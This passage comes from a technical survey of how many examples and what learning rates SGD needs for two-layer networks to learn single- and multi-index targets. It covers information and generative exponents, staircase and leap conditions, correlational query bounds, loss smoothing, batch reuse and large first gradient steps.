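
η < q^(k−2) / d

For k ≥ 3 this condition is strictest at the start, when q is smallest. Setting q = d^(-1/2) gives

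η ≲ d^(-k/2)

For k = 2, the limit is 1/d regardless of the overlap. For k = 1, η can be as large as d^(-1/2) at the start, but the limit falls to 1/d as q grows. A constant learning rate must therefore stay below d^(-max(k/2, 1)).

The number of steps follows from adding up the increases:

- For k = 1, q grows by about η per step and reaches a fixed level after about 1/η steps, so T ~ d.
- For k = 2, q grows by a fixed percentage per step. It must grow by a factor of √d, which takes about (log d)/(2η) steps, so T ~ d log d.
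- For k ≥ 3, the quantity 1/q^(k−2) falls by about (k−2)η per step. It starts at d^(k/2−1), so T ~ d^(k/2−1)/η, which is d^(k−1) at the largest allowed learning rate.

A second kind of noise leads to the same limit. Each example also pushes the neuron along v itself, by about η and with a random sign. At d = 1,000 and k = 3, this push is about a thousand times the average signal. The pushes partly cancel, so they add up to only η√T after T steps, while the signal grows in proportion to T. This accumulated noise must stay below the starting overlap, so η√T ≲ d^(-1/2). Substituting T ~ d^(k/2−1)/η again gives η ≲ d^(-k/2).

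Ben Arous and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the average loss falls steadily as q goes from 0 to 1, that single-example gradients have length about √d without heavy tails, and that the neuron starts with a positive overlap. With n examples and a learning rate slightly below 1/√(nd), the neuron then achieves strong recovery if n is much larger than

- d for k = 1,
- d (log d)² for k = 2,
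- d^(k−1) (log d)² for k ≥ 3.

Conversely, the overlap stays close to zero throughout training if n is much smaller than d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2, or d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. This holds for learning rates up to about 1/d when k ≤ 2, and up to about 1/√(nd) when k ≥ 3. The sample sizes in the two halves of the theorem differ only by logarithmic factors. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) attributes the logarithm at k = 2 to the time that even noise-free training needs to leave the random start.

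Varying the learning rate during training does not change the power of d. In *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023) set η to its best value at every step, about q^(k−2)/d. The overlap then increases by about q^(2k−3)/d per step, and for k ≥ 3 it still needs d^(k−1) steps to rise well above its initial size of d^(-1/2).

At d = 1,000, leaving out constants and all logarithms except the one in d log d, the conditions are:

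| k | Largest learning rate η | Training length T | Smallest κ + δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 10^-3 | 7,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-5 | 1 million | 1/2 |
| 4 | 10^-6 | 1 billion | 1 |
| 5 | 3 × 10^-8 | 1 trillion | 3/2 |

The last column places these learning rates in the phase diagram of Veiga and colleagues, where η = d^−(1+κ+δ). For a fixed number of neurons, η ≲ d^(-k/2) becomes

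κ + δ ≥ k/2 − 1

which is stricter than their condition κ + δ > 0 once k is above 2. Neither paper contains this line. It comes from combining their two conventions, and it treats each neuron as if it trained alone. Between 0 and k/2 − 1, a network that starts with substantial overlaps learns perfectly, while the same network started at random loses its small overlaps faster than the signal can build them up. For k = 3, the setting δ = 1/2 from the simulations of Veiga and colleagues would be just small enough, and δ = 1/4 would not. Their erf activation has k = 1, so their own runs did not meet this problem.

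If the learning rate is above the limit, the neuron's direction drifts randomly. After about 1/(η²d) steps it points in an essentially new random direction, and it starts to learn only if it reaches an overlap q with q^(k−2) > ηd. For k = 3, a learning rate three times the limit requires an overlap three times the typical one, which about one in 400 random directions has, counting both signs. At ten times the limit, the fraction is below 1 in 10^22. By this rough estimate, exceeding the limit slightly only delays learning, but exceeding it by a large factor prevents it.

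### Search and descent

Training splits into a long search phase, in which the loss barely changes, and a short descent. For the target h_3 at d = 1,000, the overlap in the noise-free equation takes about 10/η steps to rise from 0.03 to 0.5, and only 0.7/η more to reach 0.95. The first doubling, from 0.03 to 0.06, takes about half of the total steps. When the overlap reaches 0.5, with 93% of the steps done, the average loss has fallen by only one eighth, so the drop that follows is hard to predict from the loss alone.

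The search takes longer relative to the descent as d and k grow. At a constant learning rate η, the descent takes about 1/η steps. For k ≥ 3, the search is longer by a factor of d^(k/2−1), which at d = 1,000 is about 32 for k = 3 and 1,000 for k = 4. For k = 2, the factor is of order log d. Ben Arous and colleagues put the length of the descent at a multiple of d for every k, which fits a learning rate near 1/d. Descending that fast when k ≥ 3 requires raising the learning rate after the search.

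They illustrated the two phases with simulations at d = 3,000. Runs from random starts received 300,000 examples for the target z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z. The search phase used nearly all of the data, and its path varied visibly between runs. Some of this variation comes from the starting point, because for k = 3 the search time is proportional to 1/q at the start. When they started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5 instead, runs on both targets converged quickly, closely followed the noise-free path, and needed at most 1.5 million examples. The exponent therefore measures how much extra data a run needs when it starts without information about the target, and a good starting direction removes most of that need.

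For odd k, the sign of the starting overlap also matters. Half of all random starts have a negative overlap, and if the activation equals the link function, a neuron that starts there is pulled back towards zero. The theorem therefore assumes a positive start. In a network with several neurons, some will almost certainly start with a positive overlap. For an even link function, aligning with −v is just as good as aligning with v.

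### Larger learning rates do not shorten the search

The lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues left open whether a larger learning rate could do better than d^(k−1) examples. If the learning rate may be as large as 1/d, their argument rules out recovery only with fewer than about d^(k/2) examples. Barzilai and Shamir showed that a larger learning rate does not help plain online SGD with the correlation loss. Their weights start at length about 1 and may then grow freely, and the learning rate may be as large as d^(-1/2), up to logarithms. The network still needs about d^(k−1) steps before its loss changes noticeably (or d steps when k = 1).

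Their argument compares the weight vector with a random walk. After t steps of size η√d in random directions, its length is about η√(dt). Meanwhile the signal along v adds up to about ηt q^(k−1), which is ηt d^(-(k−1)/2) as long as q stays near d^(-1/2). Dividing the signal by the length gives an overlap of

√(t/d) · d^(-(k−1)/2)

This exceeds the starting overlap of d^(-1/2) only when t exceeds d^(k−1). The learning rate cancels because it multiplies both the signal and the noise.

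The proof has to account for a real gradient's dependence on the example and on all earlier steps, which a random walk doesn't have. It requires a bounded target and an activation whose slope is bounded and does not average to zero. This excludes the target z³ − 3z, which is unbounded, but allows z² exp(−z²), which has k = 4. Under the correlation loss each neuron trains independently, so the result holds even when the number of neurons grows as a power of d. Barzilai and Shamir also extended the result to deeper networks, assuming that no rare examples dominate the gradients, a condition they could not prove in general.

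### Several features: staircases and leaps

A target with several features can be much easier than its hardest term suggests. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared

z_1 z_2 z_3  and  z_1 + z_1 z_2 + z_1 z_2 z_3

where the z_i are three unknown coordinates of an input whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random. A method with fixed features needs at least order d³ examples for either target. In the mean-field regime, SGD learns the second target from order d examples but cannot learn the first from that many.

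The difference comes from the overlaps. The term z_1 z_2 z_3 pulls a neuron towards coordinate 3 with a strength proportional to q_1 q_2, the product of its overlaps with the other two coordinates. At a random start this is about 1/d, as weak as for a single feature with k = 3. In the second target, z_1 pulls the neuron towards coordinate 1 with a strength that does not shrink with d. Once q_1 is substantial, z_1 z_2 pulls the neuron towards coordinate 2 with a strength proportional to q_1. When q_2 has grown as well, q_1 q_2 is substantial and z_1 z_2 z_3 pulls the neuron towards coordinate 3.

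Abbe and colleagues call the condition behind this sequence the merged-staircase property, which means that the target's monomials can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new coordinate. They proved that the property is necessary for learning from order d examples, and sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients. Some symmetric targets have the property but still can't be learned from that many examples. The sum of z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4 and their product has the property, because the single terms introduce every coordinate in the product.

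The target z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4 lacks it, and SGD stalls on it. SGD learns the first term in about d steps, which explains half the label variance. The second term then pulls the neuron towards each remaining coordinate with a strength of only about 1/d, as in the case k = 3. The error therefore plateaus for about d² steps, or a million at d = 1,000.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure such obstacles by the leap of a target. For each ordering of the monomials, take the largest number of new coordinates that any monomial adds. The leap is the smallest such number over all orderings. It is 1 for a staircase and 3 for z_1 + z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4. They conjecture that online SGD needs about

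d^max(leap − 1, 1)

steps, up to logarithms. For the single monomial z_1 ⋯ z_8 this is d⁷. Adding the term z_1 ⋯ z_4 lowers it to d³, and adding every intermediate term lowers it to d.

For Gaussian inputs, the leap counts each new coordinate as many times as its Hermite degree, so h_k(z_1) has leap k, which is also its information exponent. Unlike the exponent, which describes only the start of training, the leap covers all of it. The Gaussian leap depends on the choice of axes. For example, z_1 + z_2 + z_1 z_2 has leap 1 in the original coordinates, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into √2 u + (u² − w²)/2, which has leap 2 because w first appears squared. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect a rotation-invariant version of the leap to be the right measure for Gaussian data.

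They proved a version of the conjecture for Gaussian inputs and nested products of Hermite polynomials, training the two layers one after the other and adding projections to keep the weights bounded. When the largest leap is D, the product of learning rate and second-layer weight is about d^(-D/2), and training takes about d^(D−1) steps. These are the same powers as for one neuron with k = D. At this constant rate, the proof allows d^((L+D)/2−1) steps for a smaller leap L, although d^(L−1) would be enough with a learning rate suited to that leap.

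In simulations the smaller leaps did seem to take only d^(L−1) steps at a constant learning rate, which the theory doesn't explain. One run used d = 100, 300 neurons and the target

z_1 + z_1 ⋯ z_5 + z_1 ⋯ z_9 + z_1 ⋯ z_14

with both layers trained together. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. SGD picked up z_1 after roughly d steps, the next two terms (leaps of 4) on a scale of d³ steps, and the last (a leap of 5) on a scale of d⁴.

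In the additive targets of Ren and colleagues, where every feature has the same exponent k > 2, learning one feature does not make the others easier to find. Their theorem therefore has the same powers of d as for a single feature, with η about d^(-k/2) and T about d^(k−1), multiplied by factors that depend on the number and strengths of the features.

### The correlational lower bound

To study how many examples gradient descent needs, theorists usually ask how many any correlational statistical query method would need. Such a method chooses a function h and receives the average of y h(x), with an error of up to some tolerance τ, but never sees individual examples. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) gives a lower bound for these methods, which include gradient descent on the average squared loss.

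The bound rests on the number of possible features. In d dimensions one can choose M unit vectors, with M enormous, whose inner products are all at most about √((log M)/d). If the link function has exponent k, the targets built on two such vectors have a correlation of about d^(-k/2) at most, ignoring logarithms. Any one function h can have a correlation above τ with only about 1/τ² of these nearly uncorrelated targets. For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer. Each query thus eliminates few candidates, and the method needs a number of queries proportional to Mτ², unless τ² is as small as the correlation between the targets. Damian and colleagues state the result for single-index models: without exponentially many queries, learning requires

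τ ≲ d^(-k/4)

again ignoring logarithms. An average over n examples has an error of about n^(-1/2), and equating this with τ gives n ≳ d^(k/2). *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) applies the same conversion to the gradient over a batch of examples. It also has a version for additive targets, by which learning many features together is as hard for these methods as learning each one separately.

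For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the bound is about 32,000 examples, compared with a million for online SGD. For k = 4, the bound is a million examples, compared with a billion. For k = 2, both numbers are about d, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Smoothing the loss

Damian and colleagues showed that online SGD can reach d^(k/2) if it follows a smoothed loss. They replace the loss at w with its average over the points

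(w + λz) / √(1 + λ²)

where z is a random unit vector at right angles to w. The smoothing is drastic. At its largest useful value, λ = d^(1/4), these points lie about 80 degrees away from w when d = 1,000.

Take k = 3, where the useful part of the loss is q³. At a displaced point the overlap is (q + λs)/√(1 + λ²), where s = z·v is random with size d^(-1/2). When q + λs is cubed and averaged, the odd powers of s cancel and

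q³ + 3qλ²/d

is left. Its slope is 3q² + 3λ²/d. At a random start q² is about 1/d, so with λ = d^(1/4) the second term is √d times as large as the first. Averaging also divides the whole signal by about λ³, but it shrinks the noisy gradient by the same factor, because the gradients at the displaced points largely cancel. The ratio of signal to noise thus improves by a factor of about √d, or 32 at d = 1,000.

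For general k ≥ 3, the number of steps becomes

T ~ d^(k−1) / λ^(2k−4)

which equals d^(k/2) at λ = d^(1/4). The theorem assumes one neuron, the correlation loss and a known link function. Damian and colleagues tested a batched version for k = 3, 4 and 5 with d from 256 to 8,192. They counted the examples needed to raise q² from 1/d to 0.5, and the fitted powers of d were close to k/2 in each case. They also conjecture that ordinary SGD on small batches can achieve the same rate without explicit smoothing, since its own noise makes it sample the loss around the current weights, but they did not prove this.

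### What the bound implies for SGD

A smoothed gradient is still a correlational query, so the success of smoothing shows that d^(k/2) is the true limit for this class of methods, up to logarithms. The limits of correlational queries alone therefore cannot be the reason plain online SGD needs d^(k−1) examples. It needs that many because it follows the local slope of the unsmoothed loss, which Ben Arous and colleagues, and Barzilai and Shamir, prove by tracking the path of SGD itself.

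The bound also does not formally apply to SGD, because the query model lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas the error of a stochastic gradient is random, with a structure set by the data. Equating τ with n^(-1/2) is a heuristic, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Abbe and colleagues note the same limitation in their query bounds for leaps, which cover gradient descent on the average loss with added noise but not online SGD.

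Barzilai and Shamir give examples where the broader statistical query model, which allows any function of x and y, leads to the wrong prediction. Suppose the label is one unknown coordinate of an input made of +1s and −1s. Their query bound suggests that the number of examples needed grows as a power of d, yet SGD on a suitable sparsely connected two-layer network finds the coordinate after about log d steps. The gap arises because an adversary could hide the coordinate using errors that are small compared with the whole gradient vector, while real sampling noise spreads evenly over all d coordinates and leaves the right one detectable.

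The correlational bound also applies only to methods that use the label linearly. Training that reuses examples or transforms the labels can beat this bound, and for such methods Tsiolis and colleagues give rates that depend on the generative exponent instead of k.

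## How a larger learning rate changes what each update can detect

Online SGD needs d^(k−1) examples, and every correlational method needs at least about d^(k/2). Both limits are derived for updates that are proportional to the label. If the label enters the update nonlinearly, training can succeed with fewer examples than either limit, and with a large enough learning rate this can happen without any change to the loss.

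### What an update proportional to the label misses

For a neuron with second-layer weight 1, the correlation loss moves the weights by η y σ′(w·x) x. This update is y times a function of the input, so its average over examples depends only on the mean label at each input. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme case, the label y = zξ, where z = v·x and ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The mean label is zero at every input, so on average the updates don't move the neuron towards v, however many examples it gets. The size of the label still carries information about v, because y² has mean z² at each input.

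Now let the neuron take a step on an example and then compute a second gradient on the same example. Write u for w·x before the first step. That step adds η y σ′(u) x to the weights, which changes their inner product with x to

u + η |x|² y σ′(u)

Since |x|² is close to d, the shift is about ηd y σ′(u). The second gradient contains y times σ′ at the shifted point, and a Taylor expansion gives

y σ′(u) + ηd y² σ″(u) σ′(u) + ½ (ηd)² y³ σ‴(u) σ′(u)² + …

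all multiplied by x. The power y^j therefore enters with weight (ηd)^(j−1), apart from constants.

A second step on a fresh example x₂ would not have this effect. The shift would be η y σ′(u) (x·x₂), which is about √d times smaller and has a random sign. It would also contain the label of the first example, which is independent of the second, so the square of a label would never appear. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) finds the same contrast for two steps on large batches. The second step can align the weights with a feature whose information exponent is above 1 only if it reuses the first step's batch.

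### The generative exponent

Once an update contains powers of the label, the information exponent k of y no longer limits what the update can detect. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent s as the smallest information exponent of T(y) over all functions T for which T(y) has finite variance. T(y) = y is one such choice, so s is never larger than k. Equivalently, s is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 for which the average of h_j(z) depends on the label.

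| Label | k | s | A transformation that reaches s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | y³ |
| h_4(z) | 4 | 2 | y² |
| zξ | none (infinite) | 2 | y² |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | y itself |

For a polynomial link function, s is at most 2. Very large labels occur only when z is far from zero, so a function that marks them correlates with z². If the polynomial is even, z and −z give the same label, so no function of the label can correlate with z, which makes s exactly 2. For every other polynomial, s is 1.

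No transformation of the labels gives the function z² exp(−z²) a component of degree 1, 2 or 3. Each label between 0 and the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above, and the probability of each value given the label is inversely proportional to its distance from 1. The average of z² − 1 is therefore zero for every label, which rules out degree 2, and the function's symmetry rules out degrees 1 and 3. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth link functions with any chosen value of s.

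The generative exponent gives a lower bound for statistical query methods, which may ask for the average of any function of x and y, up to some error. The argument is the correlational one, with joint distributions of inputs and labels in place of the labels alone. For two candidate features with overlap m, these distributions differ from unrelated data in ways that overlap at order m^s, not m^k. With m about d^(-1/2), and the same heuristic conversion from query error to sample size, any such method needs

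n ≳ d^(s/2)

unless it makes more queries than any fixed power of d. Damian and colleagues find the same threshold for tests based on low-degree polynomials of the data. They also give an algorithm that matches it, though not a neural network. It transforms the labels, builds a matrix or vector from degree-s Hermite terms, extracts a starting direction and refines it.

For s above 2, this leaves a gap, since order d examples are enough with unlimited computing time. Some algorithms outside the query model succeed with sample sizes in this gap, such as lattice methods that exploit periodic link functions when the labels have no noise. For targets with several features, *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) describes rigorous results as scarce, because the difficulty depends on how the link function couples the features.

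### From d² to d examples for z³ − 3z

The target y = z³ − 3z has k = 3. Its powers expand as

y² = 6 + 18(z² − 1) + terms of degrees 4 and 6

y³ = 324z + terms of degree 3 and higher

so y² has information exponent 2 and y³ has 1. In general, write k_j for the information exponent of y^j. In the second gradient, y^j then pulls a neuron with overlap q towards the feature with strength (ηd)^(j−1) q^(k_j − 1), apart from constants. For this target the pulls are

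- q² from y,
- ηd q from y²,
- (ηd)² from y³.

At a random start q is about d^(-1/2), and all three pulls equal 1/d when ηd = d^(-1/2), or

η = d^(-3/2)

At smaller learning rates the correlational pull is the strongest, and the neuron learns as slowly as under online SGD.

Tsiolis and colleagues turned this comparison into a theorem about sample size. In their version of batch reuse, the neuron takes a trial step at rate η and computes the second gradient there. It then goes back to w, moves along the second gradient at a separate rate ρ (γ in their notation), and rescales its weights to length 1. Suppose η is at most of order 1/d and ρ is as large as the noise allows. Up to logarithms, weak recovery then takes the smallest of the numbers

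(ηd)^(−2(j−1)) · d^max(k_j − 1, 1)

where j runs over the powers of the label in the update. This many examples are both necessary and sufficient. The weight (ηd)^(j−1) counts twice because a pull that is ten times weaker needs ten times as many steps at a given ρ, and it also needs a ρ ten times smaller to stay above the noise.

For j = 1 the formula gives d^(k−1), the requirement of online SGD. At η = 1/d the factor in front is 1, and the best power of the label gives d^(s−1), or d if s is 1 or 2. At d = 1,000, the requirements for z³ − 3z are as follows, without constants and logarithms:

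| η | ηd | Using y | Using y² | Using y³ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 | 0.01 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 billion | 1 million |
| 3 × 10^-5 | 0.03 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 10^-4 | 0.1 | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 million | 100,000 |
| 10^-3 | 1 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The squared label overtakes the label itself when d/(ηd)² = d², again at η = d^(-3/2). Tsiolis and colleagues' general formula for the transition gives the same value. Their discussion also gives η ≲ d^(-(k+1)/2), here d^(-2), as a condition for the online SGD rate. That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, since the requirement is still d² for η between d^(-2) and d^(-3/2).

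The cube never needs far fewer examples than the square, even though its exponent is lower. Exponents 1 and 2 both require about d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, and the cube has the smaller weight. The cube is also noisier, since the degree-1 term accounts for only 0.9% of the variance of y³, while the degree-2 term accounts for 20% of the variance of y². For this target, it is therefore enough for some power of the label to have exponent 2.

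The same holds for every Hermite polynomial h_k with k ≥ 3, because its square contains a degree-2 term. The formula then gives a transition at η = d^(-k/2), which is also the largest learning rate that plain online SGD can use on the same target. Above the transition, the best ρ is of the same order as η. This ρ can exceed the old limit because the stronger pull outweighs more noise.

### A fast second layer

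Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to bring in y² without a second gradient on the first layer. Their scheme, alternating SGD, first updates the second-layer weight, which starts at 1:

c = 1 + η y σ(u)

It then updates the first layer on the same example with this new value of c. The step is

ρ y c σ′(u) x = ρ [y σ′(u) + η y² σ(u) σ′(u)] x

Here η is the learning rate of the second layer. The square has weight η instead of ηd, because the gradient of the second layer contains the neuron's output σ(u) and not the long vector x. The number of examples needed is the smaller of

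d^(k−1)  and  η^(-2) d^max(k_2 − 1, 1)

For z³ − 3z, the two example counts are d² and d/η², which are equal at η = d^(-1/2), or about 0.03 at d = 1,000. When η is of order 1, about d examples suffice, and the second layer's learning rate is about d times the first layer's.

Each example appears only once in training, but both updates use it, one after the other. If both layers computed their gradients before either was updated, the change in c would affect only later examples, whose labels are independent. The scheme also resets c to 1 after every example. In a two-layer network, it produces no power of y above y². Tsiolis and colleagues extend it to sparsely connected networks with D layers, which produce powers up to y^D, under assumptions on the activation that they call difficult to verify in general.

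One experiment tested alternating SGD on z³ − 3z with d = 50 and a single neuron whose activation was the target's link function. Every run started at an overlap of 1/√d, went through its data once in batches of 128, and succeeded if the overlap reached 0.5. The experiment covered 50 values of η between 0.001 and 1, and results were averaged over 10 runs. For small η, the number of examples needed stayed constant. Above a critical η, that number fell roughly as 1/η², as the theorem predicts. Batch reuse produced the same two phases with a lower critical value. Online SGD, which has no η, showed no transition.

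The critical values fell as d rose from 25 to 75, but the runs can't confirm the exponent −1/2, since d^(-1/2) changes by a factor of only 1.7 over that range. Constants also matter at this size. With this activation, the initial pulls from y and y² are equal at η = d^(-1/2)/36, which is 0.004 at d = 50, while d^(-1/2) alone is 0.14. The theorem also assumes one example per step, but the experiment used batches larger than d.

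### From two steps to the query bound

The analysis of learning rates followed a series of results from 2024. One of these, *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024), considers batches whose size is a fixed multiple of the input dimension. It proves that two gradient steps on the same batch give the network a substantial overlap with every feature v for which some polynomial of the label correlates with v·x, where x is the input. If no analytic function of the label correlates with any direction in the span of the features, no fixed number of steps is enough.

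The simulations used one ReLU neuron, d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples. With the weights rescaled to length 1, the learning rate per example was 0.1/d, so ηd did not shrink with d. With a reused batch, the neuron gained a clear overlap with the target direction in two steps when the target was z³ − 3z, but none when it was the even function h_4. With fresh batches, it learned neither target. The comparison on z³ − 3z somewhat overstates the benefit of reuse, because a ReLU neuron without a bias has no degree-3 Hermite term, so fresh batches would have failed with any amount of data.

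The theorem disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could not lower the sample requirement below the correlational bound. Targets that are even functions need only slightly more training. According to *Repetita Iuvant* (2024), repeating data lets the network learn h_4 from about d log d examples, or about log d steps with batches of order d.

Lee and colleagues extended the result to all polynomials, and from weak recovery to small test error. They prove that for every polynomial link function, some power of the label has information exponent at most 2, and the power needed has a bound that depends only on the polynomial's degree. A network whose width is a power of log d then learns the target from d polylog(d) examples, with η slightly below 1/d. The constant multiplying d polylog(d) grows exponentially with the degree. For non-polynomial link functions, they prove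 that d^(s−1) examples suffice when s ≥ 2, under conditions on the label distribution and the activation.

For s above 2, this is still more than the query bound of d^(s/2). Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, explain the gap by the same signal-to-noise limit that applies to plain online SGD, with s in place of k. Even with the best transformation of the label, a batch gradient needs more than d^(s−1) examples to overlap with the target direction more than a random vector does.

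Their remedy combines a nonlinear function of the label with gradients averaged over many perturbed copies of the weights. This averaging resembles the smoothing that reduces the number of examples correlational methods need to d^(k/2). They prove strong recovery from about max(d, d^(s/2)) examples, and describe the method as the first gradient-based training of a two-layer network to match the query bound for every s. In simulations on z² exp(−z²), where s = 4, the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², whereas batch reuse alone would need d³. If v has only K non-zero coordinates, with K much smaller than √d, a version of the method adapted to sparse features needs about K^s examples.

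### Whether reuse itself is what helps

Full-batch gradient flow uses every example at every moment, so if reusing examples were enough, it should depend on s. Tsiolis and colleagues point out that the best known upper bounds for gradient flow still depend on k, and they take this as a sign that the learning rate also matters. Their formula supports that reading, because the weights (ηd)^(j−1) of all higher powers vanish as the step size approaches zero.

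An upper bound on the number of examples gradient flow needs does not show that it needs that many. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* notes that such bounds are often worse than those for one-pass SGD, because the proofs control the gradient at all possible weights at once. Small steps can also add up. After t full-batch steps at rate η, an example has shifted its own inner product with the weights by roughly ηtd/n. When n is of order d, this shift need not be small once ηt is of order 1, however small each step is. Dandi and colleagues similarly expected their conclusions to hold for gradient flow on a fixed dataset, because reusing the data makes the neurons' inputs correlate with the labels in a non-Gaussian way. This expectation is compatible with the theorem of Tsiolis and colleagues, because their threshold applies to schemes that use each example in one combined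 update and then discard it.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that repeating ordinary gradient steps on the same batch helps. They trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on z³ − 3z by taking 16,384 gradient steps on a single batch, and reached a low test error with a batch size roughly proportional to d. Online SGD on the same network did not even achieve weak recovery with on the order of d² examples.

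The gain is also possible without reusing data. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* observes that the two-step schemes are equivalent to online updates with a modified loss. A different loss can transform the label directly. With the absolute loss |y − f(x)| and a small output, for example, the update contains the sign of y instead of y. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of sign(y)·z is −0.44, so the transformed label has information exponent 1. A single pass over the data can then detect the feature if some neurons have second-layer weights of the right sign.

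*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss in this way for polynomials of several features. It proves that if the first layer is trained by full-batch gradient descent and then the second layer is trained, the test error goes to zero with d examples, up to factors smaller than any power of d. The learning rate must be moderately large, and the number of first-layer steps must grow with d. Too few steps leave noise in the weights, while too many turn all neurons towards the strongest feature. The theorem requires the transformed label to carry degree-2 information about every feature. Under the squared loss, the transformation only changes the sign of y, so the theorem does not cover z³ − 3z with that loss.

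Phase retrieval isolates the effect of reusing examples, because its target z² has k = s = 2 and so no transformation of the label helps. One-pass SGD needs about d log d examples to learn it. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* proves that full-batch gradient flow on the correlation loss also fails with fewer than order d log d examples. If the target and neuron both use a truncated version of z², full-batch training succeeds with order d examples, while one-pass SGD still needs d log d. Reuse therefore saves a logarithmic factor here, and whether it saves more at higher exponents is open.

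### How the algorithms differ from ordinary training

In ordinary training over several epochs, many other updates come between two visits to the same example. The theorems on batch reuse assume that the two gradients are computed one right after the other. Tsiolis and colleagues discard the trial step and keep only the move along the second gradient. Lee and colleagues keep both steps but then pull the weights most of the way back towards their previous values. They need this because with η = c/d and small c, the useful signal shrinks as a high power of c, while the loss of overlap from rescaling the weights shrinks only as c². Keeping a small fraction of the move multiplies the signal by that fraction and the rescaling loss by its square.

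These schemes also update each neuron as if it were training alone, by using either the correlation loss or a very small second layer. They fit the second layer only after the first has found the feature. Their activations are even less standard. A power of the label is useful only if the activation has the matching Hermite coefficient with the right sign, so Lee and colleagues give each neuron a polynomial activation with random coefficients. A fixed fraction of the neurons then suits any target of a given degree. For link functions that are not polynomials, they add a ReLU component so that the second layer can fit the target.

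## Large batches and very large first steps

Averaging a gradient over many examples removes most of the noise that forces online SGD to take small steps. In the extreme case, training consists of one or two very large steps on the first layer, each computed from a large batch, followed by a linear regression that fits the second layer. With so few steps, theorists can calculate the trained weights almost exactly, and often the test error too.

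### Why the first gradient is close to rank-one

Suppose the network's output is close to zero at the start. A gradient step on a batch of b examples then moves neuron i by

η c_i · average of y σ′(w_i·x) x

where the average runs over the batch. Let μ be the mean slope of the activation, which equals its degree-1 Hermite coefficient, and split σ′(w_i·x) into μ and a remainder with mean zero. The first part moves the neuron by

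η c_i μ β, with β = average of y x

The vector β is the same for every neuron, so all m neurons move along one line. The second-layer weight c_i determines only how far neuron i moves and in which direction along that line. The matrix whose rows are these moves has rank one, because every row is a multiple of β.

When b is of order d, the remainder moves each neuron about as far as β does, but in a different direction for each neuron. Random starting weights are nearly perpendicular, so the remainders of different neurons are nearly uncorrelated and don't add up along any common direction. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* for n, d and m growing in proportion. They showed that the gradient differs from its rank-one part by a fraction of at most about (log n)²/√n in operator norm, which is the most that a matrix can stretch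 a vector of length 1.

With a single feature v, β is the target's degree-1 coefficient times v, plus noise of length about √(d/b) for labels of variance 1. If the degree-1 term accounts for half of that variance, the cosine between β and v is about 0.58 at b = d and 0.91 at b = 10d. With several features, β points towards the sum of the features weighted by their degree-1 coefficients. If the target has no degree-1 term, β contains only noise.

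### A small step and one that grows with the width

Ba and colleagues took one gradient step on the first layer while holding the random second-layer weights, of size about 1/√m, fixed. They then fitted the second layer on n fresh examples by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The target was a single-index model with a degree-1 term. Their benchmark was the error of the best linear predictor, which equals the variance of the target's nonlinear part. When n, d and m grow in proportion, kernel methods and networks with fixed random first-layer weights cannot achieve a lower error than this.

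They compared two step sizes:

- small: η = Θ(1)
- large: η = Θ(√m)

The step sizes Θ(1) and Θ(√m) already apply to first-layer weights of length 1. The update includes a factor √m that cancels the 1/√m in front of the network's output, so the full factors multiplying the gradient of the loss are of order √m and m. Because c_i is about 1/√m, the small step moves each neuron by about 1/√m, and the large step moves it by about its own length. Steps much smaller than Θ(1) leave the test error unchanged, while steps much larger than Θ(√m) make the update much larger than the initial weights.

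The small step has an effect only because all neurons move along the same β, which changes the weight matrix by about as much as its own operator norm. Ba and colleagues proved that the step lowers the test error of the fitted network whenever the activation and the target both have a degree-1 term. The gain vanishes when m is much larger than d. For odd activations, they also proved that regression on the trained neurons gives the same test error as regression on noisy linear functions of the input. This property, called Gaussian equivalence, means that the network cannot beat the best linear predictor. In their experiments, the equivalence eventually failed after more steps.

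After the large step, the input to a neuron is roughly κz + ξ, where z = v·x, κ depends on the neuron's second-layer weight, and ξ is nearly independent Gaussian noise. Averaging many neurons with similar κ removes the noise and leaves a smoothed version of σ as a function of z. Let τ be the smallest mean squared error with which such a smoothed activation, for any κ, fits the link function g. For bounded activations and a large enough ratio n/d, the test error is at most

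10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n)

with a constant C. If g and σ are both the error function erf, τ is zero at κ = √3, and the test error falls in proportion to d/n. If both are tanh, the error also ends up below the benchmark. The erf target is an easy one, since a linear predictor already explains about 91% of its variance. Ba and colleagues stress that the advantage holds only for certain pairs of g and σ, and expect that other targets would need more than one step, even with a single feature.

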